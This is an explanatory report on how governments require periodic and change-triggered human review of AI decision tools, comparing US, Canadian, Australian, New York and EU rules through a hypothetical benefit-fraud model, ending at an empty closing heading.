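# Human review of AI decisions in government: annual reviews, reviews after changes, and whether they catch new risks

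## What is a periodic human review, and how does it differ from checking each decision?

Government agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to investigate and which visa applications need a closer look. Laws and internal policies commonly call for human review, meaning that a person examines what the system has produced and can act on it. The term covers both an official who reads one file before stopping one payment and a team that spends three weeks every spring assessing whether the whole system should stay in use.

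The UK's public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 by November 2025, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. Some of these look for welfare fraud or score the risk in claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The government estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

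Suppose an agency of this sort receives 10,000 benefit claims a month. A model scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. It flags any claim that scores above 80, and the agency then holds the payment and sends the file to a caseworker. The caseworker either confirms the flag, which opens a full investigation, or releases the money. In January the model flags 500 claims, and each of the agency's 25 caseworkers gets 20.

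### Three kinds of human review

The most familiar kind of human review happens before a decision takes effect. A caseworker opens a flagged claim, reads the bank statements, may phone the claimant, and decides whether to release the payment. Releasing it despite the flag is an *override*, an official's decision not to follow the system's recommendation.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out some of the conditions that determine how useful this check is. ADM is automated decision-making, and the UK GDPR is the main data protection law. The official needs the authority to change the outcome, training in the system's limits, and the data behind the decision, and must be involved early enough to affect the outcome. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person. If an official checks only a few files now and then, the others have no meaningful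 human involvement.

A person may also review a decision afterwards because the claimant asked. The ICO reserves the term "human intervention" for a review that someone requests after a fully automated decision, and in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) it warns against confusing this with officials' role in making decisions. Ordinary benefit appeals serve a similar purpose when a caseworker made the decision. An appeal can add the claimant's own account, which the caseworker never had. For example, the claimant might explain that a suspicious deposit was a loan from a sister and provide her letter as evidence.

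The caseworker's check and the appeal are both *case-level review*: a person examines one AI-assisted decision. In a *periodic review*, people re-examine a whole system already in use, on a schedule and without deciding any individual claim. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House budget office memorandum that is no longer in force, Young (2024) told US agencies to ask whether the setting, the risks, the benefits or the agency's own needs had changed. Agencies also had to test the system again under real-world conditions and involve an internal authority with no direct part in developing or operating it. Young listed the oversight of individual decisions and the handling of appeals as separate duties, so handling appeals did not count as a periodic review.

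Reviewers usually compare the system with its *impact assessment*, a record written before launch and updated later that covers the system's purpose, data sources, expected benefits, risks and safeguards. For the fraud model, it might record an expectation that the model will flag about 5% of claims, that four in ten flagged claims will prove wrongful, and that flag rates will be roughly equal across groups. Without figures like these, a reviewer a year later has little basis for judging whether the system is working as expected.

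Automated monitoring is separate from both periodic review and checking each decision, although a periodic review draws on it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature survey, distinguishes scheduled evaluation of accumulated data from real-time evaluation and describes hybrids of the two. A dashboard can count flags every night, but people have to decide whether the agency still needs the model.

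### What each kind of review can see

Suppose 1,000 of the agency's monthly claims come from people born abroad. In January the model flags 50 of them (5%), the same rate as for everyone else. By December it flags 100 (10%), while the rate for everyone else is still 5%.

This is nearly invisible to a caseworker. A typical pile held 20 files in January, two of them from claimants born abroad, and holds 22 in December, four of them from claimants born abroad. Even if nothing had changed, a caseworker would have received four or more such files in about 13% of months by chance, so in any ordinary month around three of the 25 caseworkers would have had a pile that looked like December's. A caseworker who did grow suspicious still would not know how many people born abroad had applied, because caseworkers don't see unflagged claims. The caseworker sees only one slightly odd flag, on somebody with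 regular wages and a tidy rent record, and releases the payment.

The same change is hard to miss in a periodic review if somebody thinks to break the figures down by group, because 5% then appears in one column and 10% in the next. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call work at this level "systemic oversight" and contrast it with "real-time oversight", in which a person corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm. They give fairness between groups as one example of what an overseer has to judge from aggregate data over many decisions.

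A flag rate can double because the model is wrong or because fraud in that group rose, so reviewers also have to check what happened after each flag. If full investigations would have found 20 wrongful claims among January's 50 flags and still only 20 among December's 100, the whole increase is false alarms. To work this out, reviewers need good records of what officials did and found after each flag, as well as the scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that reviewing aggregate performance needs "a record of actions, not of predictions".

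Caseworkers also never see the fraudulent claims that the model failed to flag, and claimants who were paid have no reason to appeal. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) shows how many cases can be missed this way. It reports an audit of a Latin American country's model for scoring children's risk, using a dataset of 3.9 million children. At the threshold in use, the model detected 73% of the children who ended up separated from their families. It scored roughly one in four of them as not at risk, so a caseworker who handled only the flagged children would never have seen the others. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes the more general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers and not only on how competent they are, though it did not test reviewers' effectiveness.

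The remedy is to review some unflagged cases as well. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling the decision logs at a set rate, giving 10% as an example, and including both positive and negative outcomes. For the fraud model, the most informative version is a *random audit sample*, in which investigators fully check claims drawn by chance, whether or not they were flagged. Spot checks are useful for judging the system, even though they don't sufficiently protect an individual claimant.

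Appeals also give a partial view of the system. The ICO points out that if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system itself may have a fault. But appeal figures leave out claimants who give up without challenging a decision.

One weakness of periodic review is delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human *in the loop*, who approves each decision, from one *on the loop*, who watches and steps in on exceptions, and one *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Review from over the loop is the version that scales, but it "sees individual harm late". Someone the model wrongly flags in February may fall behind on rent long before a December review finds the pattern.

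Missing data are another difficulty. The fraud agency may not record where claimants were born, in which case the two columns do not exist. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes this problem at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. DUO's risk-profiling algorithm scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. To test it for bias, auditors relied on aggregated figures on country of birth and origin from the national statistics office.

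### How a system's risks change after launch

A single thorough test before launch would be enough if nothing moved afterwards. Plenty does, and often without anyone touching the model.

Some of the movement is *drift*, a change over time that alters a system's performance. The change can be in the data the system receives or in the link between those data and the outcome. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the standard notation. Here, X is the facts on a claim and Y is whether the claim is fraudulent. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the mix of claims coming in. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of fraud given the same facts.

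The fraud agency might see feature drift when it replaces its paper form with an online one and people start to fill in boxes that they used to leave blank. The population can also change, for example when a car plant closes and thousands of first-time claimants arrive with large redundancy payments in their accounts. If large deposits were mostly linked to undeclared income in the model's training data, the model will flag many of these people because of their redundancy payments.

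A change in the law produces concept drift. Suppose parliament raises the amount people may earn while on the benefit. Earnings of £900 a month used to suggest a wrongful claim but are now lawful. The claims look the same as before, and the model still applies the old rule.

The difference matters to a reviewer because detecting each kind of drift takes different evidence. Software can detect feature drift from the claims alone, by comparing this month's with last year's. To detect concept drift, it has to examine the model's errors, so somebody must first establish which claims were fraudulent, which can take months. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also sorts drift by severity, speed, frequency and whether it recurs. For example, a new law takes effect on a particular day, a population ages over decades, and seasonal workers come back every autumn.

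Other changes are deliberate, though the people who make them may not be thinking about risk. For example, the housing department might start using the scores to rank applicants for emergency flats. A high score that used to cause a delay may now prevent someone from getting a home, and nobody has tested the model for that use. The supplier might also release an update that is more accurate on average but makes kinds of mistakes that caseworkers have never learned to spot. The EDPS advises organisations to re-evaluate their oversight arrangements with every update because a change in the system's logic can make earlier staff training obsolete.

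Moving the threshold can weaken human review, even though it looks like the smallest change and leaves the tested model as it was. Suppose a manager under pressure to find savings lowers the threshold from 80 to 70, and flags rise from 500 a month to 1,200. Each caseworker now has 48 files instead of 20 and less than half as much time for each, while more than twice as many people depend on the review.

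The last change is in the staff, who can develop *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice too readily and overlook evidence against it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, names the system's design and the context of its use among the causes. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EDPS, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. It also suggests that people hold back from overriding a system because they may feel unqualified to challenge it or fear the consequences if it later proves right. A caseworker can be blamed for releasing a payment that turns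 out to be fraudulent, but confirming a false flag looks like caution.

This reliance may well grow after launch. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, and that the system now does the work that gave them that practice. This is more an argument than a measurement, but a reviewer can look for signs of it. If the agency's caseworkers overrode 30% of flags in January and only 10% in December, either the model improved or the caseworkers stopped looking, and the override rate alone can't show which. But if false alarms rose that year, overrides should have risen too. The EDPS checklist has more direct tests, such as slipping simulated errors into the queue or having staff decide some cases without the system.

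### Why the two levels need separate evidence

Suppose the caseworkers override all 50 extra false flags in December. Case-level review has worked, but 50 more people born abroad still wait for their money that month, and another 50 will in January, because an override corrects one file without changing the model. Conversely, people doing a periodic review might catch the doubled flag rate within weeks and have the supplier fix it, while the caseworkers keep confirming the remaining flags without really reading the files.

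Two questions therefore need separate evidence: whether people who examine one case at a time correct the system's errors, and whether periodic reviews find new risks in time to prevent harm. If officials in an experiment miss most of a system's mistakes, that is weak evidence against yearly reviews. A well-run review programme is also weak evidence that anyone checks individual files carefully.

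## What do governments require, and how often?

In March 2024 the US government told its agencies to review their most consequential AI systems at least once a year, and again after any *significant modification*. A modification is significant if earlier tests, training or documents no longer match the system. The rule lasted about a year, and its replacement sets no interval. Canada, Australia, New York State and the European Union have different requirements. Under some of them, the agency with the fraud model could go through the whole year in which its flags went wrong without having to review the model.

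### The American rule of 2024

The yearly rule came from memorandum M-24-10, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covered AI that served as a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of safeguards, called the *minimum practices*, to each such system. They had to stop using any system that fell short until it complied, although they could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year.

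Periodic review was one of these practices, and OMB deliberately separated it from automated monitoring. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a response to public comments on the draft, explained that continuous monitoring is mostly technical and looks for changes in how a system functions, while periodic human review is "a more holistic assessment". Reviewers had to repeat the real-world tests and judge whether the existing safeguards still dealt with the system's old and new risks.

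The independence rule was stricter for the yearly review than for the evaluation before launch. Before launch, the office that evaluated a system could not have been directly involved in developing it. For the yearly review, Young also ruled out oversight by anyone directly involved in operating it. The head of the fraud unit might therefore have evaluated a purchased model before launch, but could not have provided the independent oversight a year later. This makes sense because by then the unit's savings figures may depend on the model. Operators could still do much of the work, because the outside authority only had to oversee and consider the review.

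The memorandum adds practical details in three footnotes. According to one, a review may sometimes require a program evaluation, a formal study of how far the AI is advancing the agency's mission. Another recommends that agencies consider customer feedback when they review services that deal directly with the public, which gives reviewers evidence that the system's own logs don't contain. Under the last, if a system was already running when the memorandum came out and its risks proved unacceptable, the agency had to work out how to retire it safely without seriously disrupting essential government functions.

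If a review found a new risk, agencies had to reduce it by changing the AI or adding manual safeguards, such as stricter human intervention. If the risk was still unacceptable, they had to stop using the system as soon as practicable.

The yearly cycle had barely started when OMB withdrew M-24-10. OMB had first proposed a deadline of 1 August 2024, but moved it back four months after many commenters called it too aggressive. An agency that put its practices in place on the final deadline had until December 2025 to finish its first yearly review, and the withdrawal came before then. The memorandum is still useful for its wording, but it left almost no record of how yearly federal reviews perform.

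### What replaced it

OMB's current rule, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 3 April 2025), merges the earlier categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, *high-impact AI*. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to services. A US version of the fraud model would probably qualify, because OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for detecting fraudulent use of government services. Having a caseworker confirm each flag does not by itself remove the model from this category, but the agency could argue that the caseworker's own reading of the file, rather than the score, is the principal basis for the decision.

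The review clause is much looser. Agencies "must conduct testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". OMB defines neither "periodic" nor "feasible". "Where feasible" also seems to apply to the testing, which the old rule required in every review.

The review is also narrower. Reviewers now look for adverse impacts on the system's performance and security, including any that may violate privacy or civil rights law, but they no longer have to ask whether the agency still needs the system. If the fraud model worked as designed but cost more than it recovered, a review under the 2024 rules should have caught that. Under M-25-21, that question belongs in the impact assessment, which must set out the expected benefit compared with existing processes. The agency must update the assessment periodically "as appropriate".

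The timetable has also moved into the impact assessment, which must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and requirements for reassessing the system after a significant modification. Each agency sets its own schedule, so one could choose every three months for its fraud model and another every four years for a near copy, and both would meet the requirement for a schedule.

OMB requires someone within the agency who took no part in developing the system to review the impact assessment and identify concerns or gaps. It no longer bars people who operate the system from being the reviewer. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign, which is a strength because it records who made the decision. But OMB does not expressly require an independent reviewer for the later periodic reviews.

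The new rule keeps two parts of the old one, in firmer language. Agencies must design their ongoing monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context of use. They must also safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices, which they had a year to implement and document. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from these practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the practices where practicable.

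### A yearly check on waivers

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary with the justification. The waiver needs a new certification every year, and the agency must reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly.

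Some public commenters in 2023 thought chief AI officers would have too much discretion, and they proposed time limits, periodic reviews of waivers, or no waivers at all. OMB responded by adding the yearly certification and the public summaries, and it kept both in M-25-21.

An agency can skip periodic review more easily by concluding that it is not feasible than by getting a waiver. If the fraud agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver, the agency must justify it publicly and reassess it within a year. If officials instead conclude that review is not feasible, M-25-21 requires no yearly check of that conclusion and no separate public notice, though the agency must still document how it implements the minimum practices and be ready to show OMB. Outsiders are therefore less likely to notice when an agency skips review this way.

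OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies, with limited exceptions, to inventory their AI uses every year and to provide information about waivers. An inventory can show that a system exists and what safeguards the agency reports, but filling it in is not the same as testing the system again.

### The position in late 2026

M-25-21 still appeared to be the governing rule in the autumn of 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for contracts to buy large language models, including a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. That memorandum does not amend M-25-21's review clause, and it expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence"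 with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

Changes inside individual agencies may matter more. The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive took effect in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), it follows M-25-21 on sharing code and models but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers have no expiry date and don't require independent review or notice to Congress or the public.

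The directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly certification should still apply when the officer waives one of the federal minimum practices. But OMB's conditions don't cover requirements the department adds itself. If it promised to review every immigration tool each spring, the officer could waive that promise without meeting those conditions.

An agency can also avoid all of these duties, including reviews, by deciding that a system is not high-impact. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for pre-employment screening in federal jobs is high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM, the government's personnel agency, advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants, or quality control before a job offer, probably fall outside the category that needs extra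 risk management. That may be right for a tool that only checks whether a form is complete, but it is harder to accept for one that shapes which applicants a manager reads about first.

### Canada, Australia and New York

Like M-25-21, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, last amended in June 2025, lets the agency decide how often to review a system. Before launch, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. It must then review and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. It must also publish the results.

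Canada also requires peer review for systems above the lowest impact level. Qualified experts examine the system, and the department publishes their review or a plain-language summary. The experts may come from another public body, a university or a contractor. This brings in people from outside the project, which M-25-21 does not require. However, the peer review takes place before the system goes into use, so it cannot detect later changes, such as a car plant closing or the flag rate for one group doubling. The scheduled update has to catch those.

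Australia still requires agencies to review high-risk uses of AI at least every 12 months, under version 2.0 of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025. A designated board or senior executive is responsible for governing these uses. The 12-month rule is similar to the American rule of 2024, but it applies only to uses that the agency itself has rated high-risk. An agency that rates its fraud model as medium-risk avoids the rule without asking for an exemption.

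New York's law is the strictest about what an agency must do after a bad result. The LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, required an impact assessment before a system was used, at least every two years after that, and before any material change. If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and the information it had produced, even if the supplier was working on a fix.

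Amendments in early 2025 narrowed the Act, focusing it on tools for employment decisions and a public inventory of state AI systems. A New Yorker whose benefit claim an AI model has flagged therefore can't count on the two-year cycle, even though summaries of the original Act still describe it as covering automated decisions by state agencies in general. The 2024 text is safer to use as an example for other laws than as a description of what benefit agencies must do now.

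### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no fixed interval for public agencies to review the high-risk systems they use. It places several continuing duties on *deployers* (organisations that use a system), as distinct from *providers* (organisations that develop a system and put it on the market).

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority. A doubling in the rate at which the system wrongly flags people born abroad could well count as such a risk, but deployers would have to act only after someone had found it.

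Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the agency will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how human oversight and complaints will work. The agency must update the assessment only if it considers that any of these elements has changed or is out of date. Article 27 doesn't set a deadline for checking, so an agency that never checks may never have to update its assessment.

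These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as public benefits, policing and migration. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030, unless a significant change in their design brings them under the rules sooner. An older fraud model could therefore run for years before these duties apply to it, although data protection law applies throughout.

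### The rules side by side

| Rule | Interval | Trigger between reviews | Reviewer | Publication | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-24-10 (2024–25) | At least yearly | Significant modification of the system or its context | Oversight by an internal authority outside development and operation | Summaries of waivers, but not the reviews | Reduce the risk or stop use |
| US, M-25-21 (since April 2025) | The agency's own schedule, with human review "where feasible" | Significant modification | For the impact assessment, someone in the agency outside development | Summaries of waivers, but not the reviews | Discontinue a system that does not comply |
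| Canada, directive as amended in June 2025 | The agency's own schedule | Change in functionality or scope | The agency, with expert peer review before launch above the lowest level | Impact assessment, and the peer review or a summary | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board, with no automatic halt |
| Australia, policy v2.0 | At least every 12 months for high-risk uses | Material change in the use | The agency, under a designated board or senior executive | A general statement on the agency's use of AI | No set penalty |
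| New York, LOADinG Act as signed in 2024 | At least every two years | Before a material change | The agency, with a signature from someone responsible for human review | The assessment, with redactions allowed | Cease use if the assessment finds bias |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | None | The agency considers its assessment out of date | The agency | A summary in an EU database, with policing and migration entries kept from the public | Suspend use if it presents a risk; fines for some breaches, if the member state applies them to public bodies |

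The consequences in the last column can depend on what a review finds or on whether it was done at all. New York requires an agency to stop using a system if an assessment finds bias, so an agency that skips the assessment doesn't trigger that duty. M-24-10 covered both cases. An agency had to act on an unacceptable risk, and it had to stop using a system if it had not followed the minimum practices, which included review. M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop using systems that don't follow the minimum practices, but it sets no date for reviews and requires them only where feasible, so a missed review is hard to prove.

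### Fixed and flexible intervals

Officials defended the 2025 rules mainly as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy said that the rules would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing for a widening gap in the government's use of AI. OMB also argues that safeguards should match the risk of the intended use and that agencies should avoid redundant work.

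Federal AI systems vary widely, as the officials behind the yearly rule acknowledged. In 2024, OMB declined to require uniform notices to the public because agencies make such different decisions. It also pointed out that testing a tool that summarises news articles has little in common with testing one that reviews applications for veterans' benefits. A model that works on stable data may need less frequent review than one whose supplier changes it every month.

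Staff time is the best practical argument for flexibility. Suppose an agency has 60 high-impact systems and one qualified review team, which needs three weeks for a full review. The team can complete 16 reviews in 48 working weeks. Reviewing every system yearly would require almost four such teams, and an agency that could not hire them might reduce each review to an afternoon with a checklist. With a flexible schedule, the team could review the eight most dangerous systems every year and use its other eight reviews for the rest. But each of the remaining 52 systems would then be reviewed only once every six and a half years, which is a long gap for a system that OMB classes as high-impact.

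The 2024 US rule set a minimum of one review a year, so agencies could already review a volatile system every month. The 2025 change let them wait longer than a year. The case for that change therefore depends on some consequential systems being safe to leave unreviewed for that long. Neither OMB nor the officials who announced the change gave an example of such a system.

The main argument for reviewing on a fixed date is that the review happens even if nobody has noticed a problem. An agency has an obvious reason to review a system after a supplier's update or a new law, but it may not notice a gradual change in who applies. Under the EU's approach, the people who must decide whether an assessment is out of date may be the same people who missed the change.

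Fixed dates are easier to enforce, too. An inspector can check in minutes whether an agency has reviewed a system in the past 12 months. To show that a four-year schedule is too long, the inspector has to understand the system and argue about its risks, probably with the people who chose the schedule. The commenters who worried about waivers in 2023 similarly thought that an official who can excuse the agency from a safeguard should have to defend that choice again at a known time. OMB accepted this point for waivers and still applies it. An agency's choice of its own review dates seems to need at least as much checking.

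## What change to a system should trigger a new review?

A review after a significant change happens only if an official decides that the change was significant, whereas a yearly review follows the calendar. That official may be the one who wants the change, and usually works from a legal definition. These definitions differ most over small technical changes and changes outside the software.

### The legal tests

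Under M-25-21, a change is a significant modification if it meaningfully alters the AI's impact and so makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The people misled could include those who use the system, oversee it or are affected by it. Suppose caseworkers at the fraud agency have read in their manual that four in ten flags prove right. If a change lowers the true figure to one in four, the manual is misleading, even if the code stayed the same.

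OMB's definition also covers changes to "the conditions or context" of use, but the duty that relies on it is worded more narrowly. Agencies must set requirements for reassessment after significant modifications "to an underlying AI system". An agency that changed only how its staff use the scores could therefore argue that the duty doesn't apply. That reading seems strained given the definition, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

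*N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503* requires an agency to complete an impact assessment, including tests for accuracy and discrimination, before making any material change to a tool if the change "may change the outcome or effect". A possible effect is enough. The section doesn't define "material", and it covers only changes to the tool itself. It was still in state law in February 2026 and expires in July 2028. Since the 2025 amendments, it probably doesn't cover benefit models, but its rule for when to reassess is easy to apply to them.

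In the EU, changes to a high-risk AI system are compared with its *conformity assessment*, the check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying this definition.

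A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, and whoever made the change may legally become the system's provider. A benefit agency that alters a purchased model could therefore take on the supplier's duties, which gives it a strong reason to conclude that the alteration was minor. The supplier also has some control over which changes count as substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A provider that foresees more changes in that assessment will have fewer treated as substantial later.

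Canada relies on examples. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these changes count as significant:

- upgrading the system's analytical capabilities or functioning
- changing the population of clients it affects
- using it to deliver a related service
- using it to deliver a different service, including when one department gives it to another

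These do not:

- regular maintenance
- retraining that doesn't significantly affect the analytical capabilities or functioning
- security patches
- moving the system unchanged to a different host, such as a cloud service

Neither list is exhaustive. The government wrote them to determine when a system that predates April 2020 comes under the directive, but newer systems that are significantly modified also need a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The department may also have to update its privacy and security assessments and its legal advice. The lists are quick to use, and the entry on client population is valuable because an engineer might not think of new claimants as a change to the system.

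### Can anyone know that retraining changed nothing?

A security patch should not change any scores, and a technician can confirm this by running old claims through the system before and after the patch. Retraining is meant to change the scores, and nobody knows whether it has significantly affected the system's functioning until they test the new version. Without that test, a department can't know whether the retraining qualifies for Canada's exemption.

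Suppose the fraud agency retrains its model on the past year's claims and leaves the threshold at 80. The share of claimants born abroad who are flagged rises from 5% (50 of 1,000) to 9.5% (95 of 1,000), while the share for everyone else falls from 5% (450 of 9,000) to 4.5% (405 of 9,000). The new version still flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and four in ten flags still prove right, so a manager who looked only at those two figures would reasonably call the change routine.

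In a similar example from CERRE, a personnel department regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE treats this as a grey area under the EU test.

The old version may also have biased the new data. Investigators mostly open files that it flagged, so the past year's records contain few confirmed cases of the kinds of fraud it doesn't flag. If caseworkers confirmed some flags without reading the files properly, the new version is trained on their mistakes as if they were correct.

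Still, there is a good case against requiring a full review each time. A model becomes outdated if it is never retrained on recent claims. If a full review takes three weeks, a model retrained every month would need 36 weeks of review a year, and the agency would probably retrain it less often.

To decide whether a full review is worth doing, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same month's claims and compare the flags, overall and by group. This needs no new investigations because it shows only where the versions disagree, not which one is right about a claim that nobody has investigated. If only 30 claims in 10,000 are flagged differently and the group rates hold steady, the exemption seems reasonable. If 300 are flagged differently, or one group's rate nearly doubles, someone should find out why.

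### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022, Congress expressly allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

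The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled device software, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** This lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states whether the software will make them automatically, and whether they will reach every user or only some sites.
- **A modification protocol.** This explains which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, what results a new version must achieve before release, and how users will learn about the update.
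- **An impact assessment.** This covers the benefits and risks of each planned change, and of all of them together. It is narrower than the impact assessments that government agencies write for whole systems.

A plan for the fraud model might allow monthly retraining on the same data fields. It might let the agency release a new version only if at least 38% of its flags prove correct in testing, and if the flag rates for people born abroad and for everyone else are within one percentage point of each other. The retrained version above would fail because its rates are five points apart. The agency wouldn't have to debate whether the retraining was significant, because it would have set the limits before it had a new version it wanted to use.

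A plan covers a change only if it describes that change and the new version passes the plan's tests. It generally can't cover a new intended use. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, but would normally need a new submission before marketing it for detecting tumours.

A benefit agency that borrows this idea loses an important safeguard, because the FDA is an outside regulator that can reject a weak plan. M-25-21 requires each agency to write reassessment requirements, which are an obvious place for such a plan, but the agency would be approving its own limits.

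A planned change to one system can also cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm limits on the ward, which are looser for low-risk patients. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the other two were validated with the old scores, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen if a housing department used the fraud scores and learned of each retraining only afterwards, if at all.

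### Five changes to one fraud model

The table shows whether each test would require a new assessment after a change that the fraud agency might make or experience. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since no court or regulator has ruled on these examples.

| Change | US, M-25-21 | Canada | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on new data | Only if earlier tests or documents now mislead | No, unless it significantly affects functioning | Yes, beforehand, if the change is material | No if planned; otherwise only if it affects compliance or purpose |
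| Threshold lowered from 80 to 70 | Probably | Unclear, as neither list mentions it | Probably, beforehand | Unclear; no if the provider foresaw it |
| Extended to a second benefit | Yes | Yes | Probably, beforehand | Yes, if the assessed purpose was one benefit |
| Caseworker's check removed | Probably | Probably | The section assumes that human review continues | Probably |
| Governing law amended | Arguable | No | No | No |

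Changing the threshold is the clearest case of a small technical change with a large effect. At a threshold of 80, the model flags 500 claims a month and 200 prove wrongful, so 300 people are delayed by mistake. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 700 flags. These cases are weaker, so suppose only 105 prove wrongful. The agency now catches 305 wrongful claims a month, but it delays 895 people by mistake, and only about one flag in four is right.

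That should satisfy OMB's definition, because the old evaluation and the caseworkers' manual both still give four in ten. In Canada, the department would have to rely on the guide's general description of modifications to scope or functionality "that could impact the decision". That description seems to cover the change, but an official who checked only the two lists could easily miss it. CERRE discusses an employer that lowers a hiring tool's cut-off through the supplier's settings page. The tool's risks may shift even though its code and training data stay the same, and CERRE leaves open whether the change is substantial. A supplier that provides the setting can say it foresaw people using it.

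Extending the model to a disability benefit is easier to classify as a change that should trigger a new review, because the claimants, evidence and rules are all different. The main uncertainty is in the EU, where the original purpose already covers the new benefit if the supplier described it as "detecting fraud in benefit claims".

Removing the caseworker doesn't change the model's accuracy, so a reviewer who tested only the model would find nothing wrong. But the 300 people with false flags would no longer have anyone to release their money before an investigation begins. Any notice telling claimants that an official will look at their file would also be false. The change could breach other rules whether or not it triggers a review. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight, and the EU requires human oversight for high-risk systems. New York's section applies to tools that agencies use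 with "continued and operational meaningful human review", so a new assessment alone wouldn't make the arrangement lawful.

The rules are weakest when the law changes but the tool doesn't, for example when an earnings limit rises and the model doesn't reflect it. New York's test, Canada's examples and the EU's definition don't cover this case because nobody has modified the tool. OMB's definition could cover it because it includes "conditions or context", but the duty itself is worded more narrowly, so even that is uncertain. A scheduled review might catch the problem, but until then the agency would have to notice it on its own.

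### Small changes that never trigger a review

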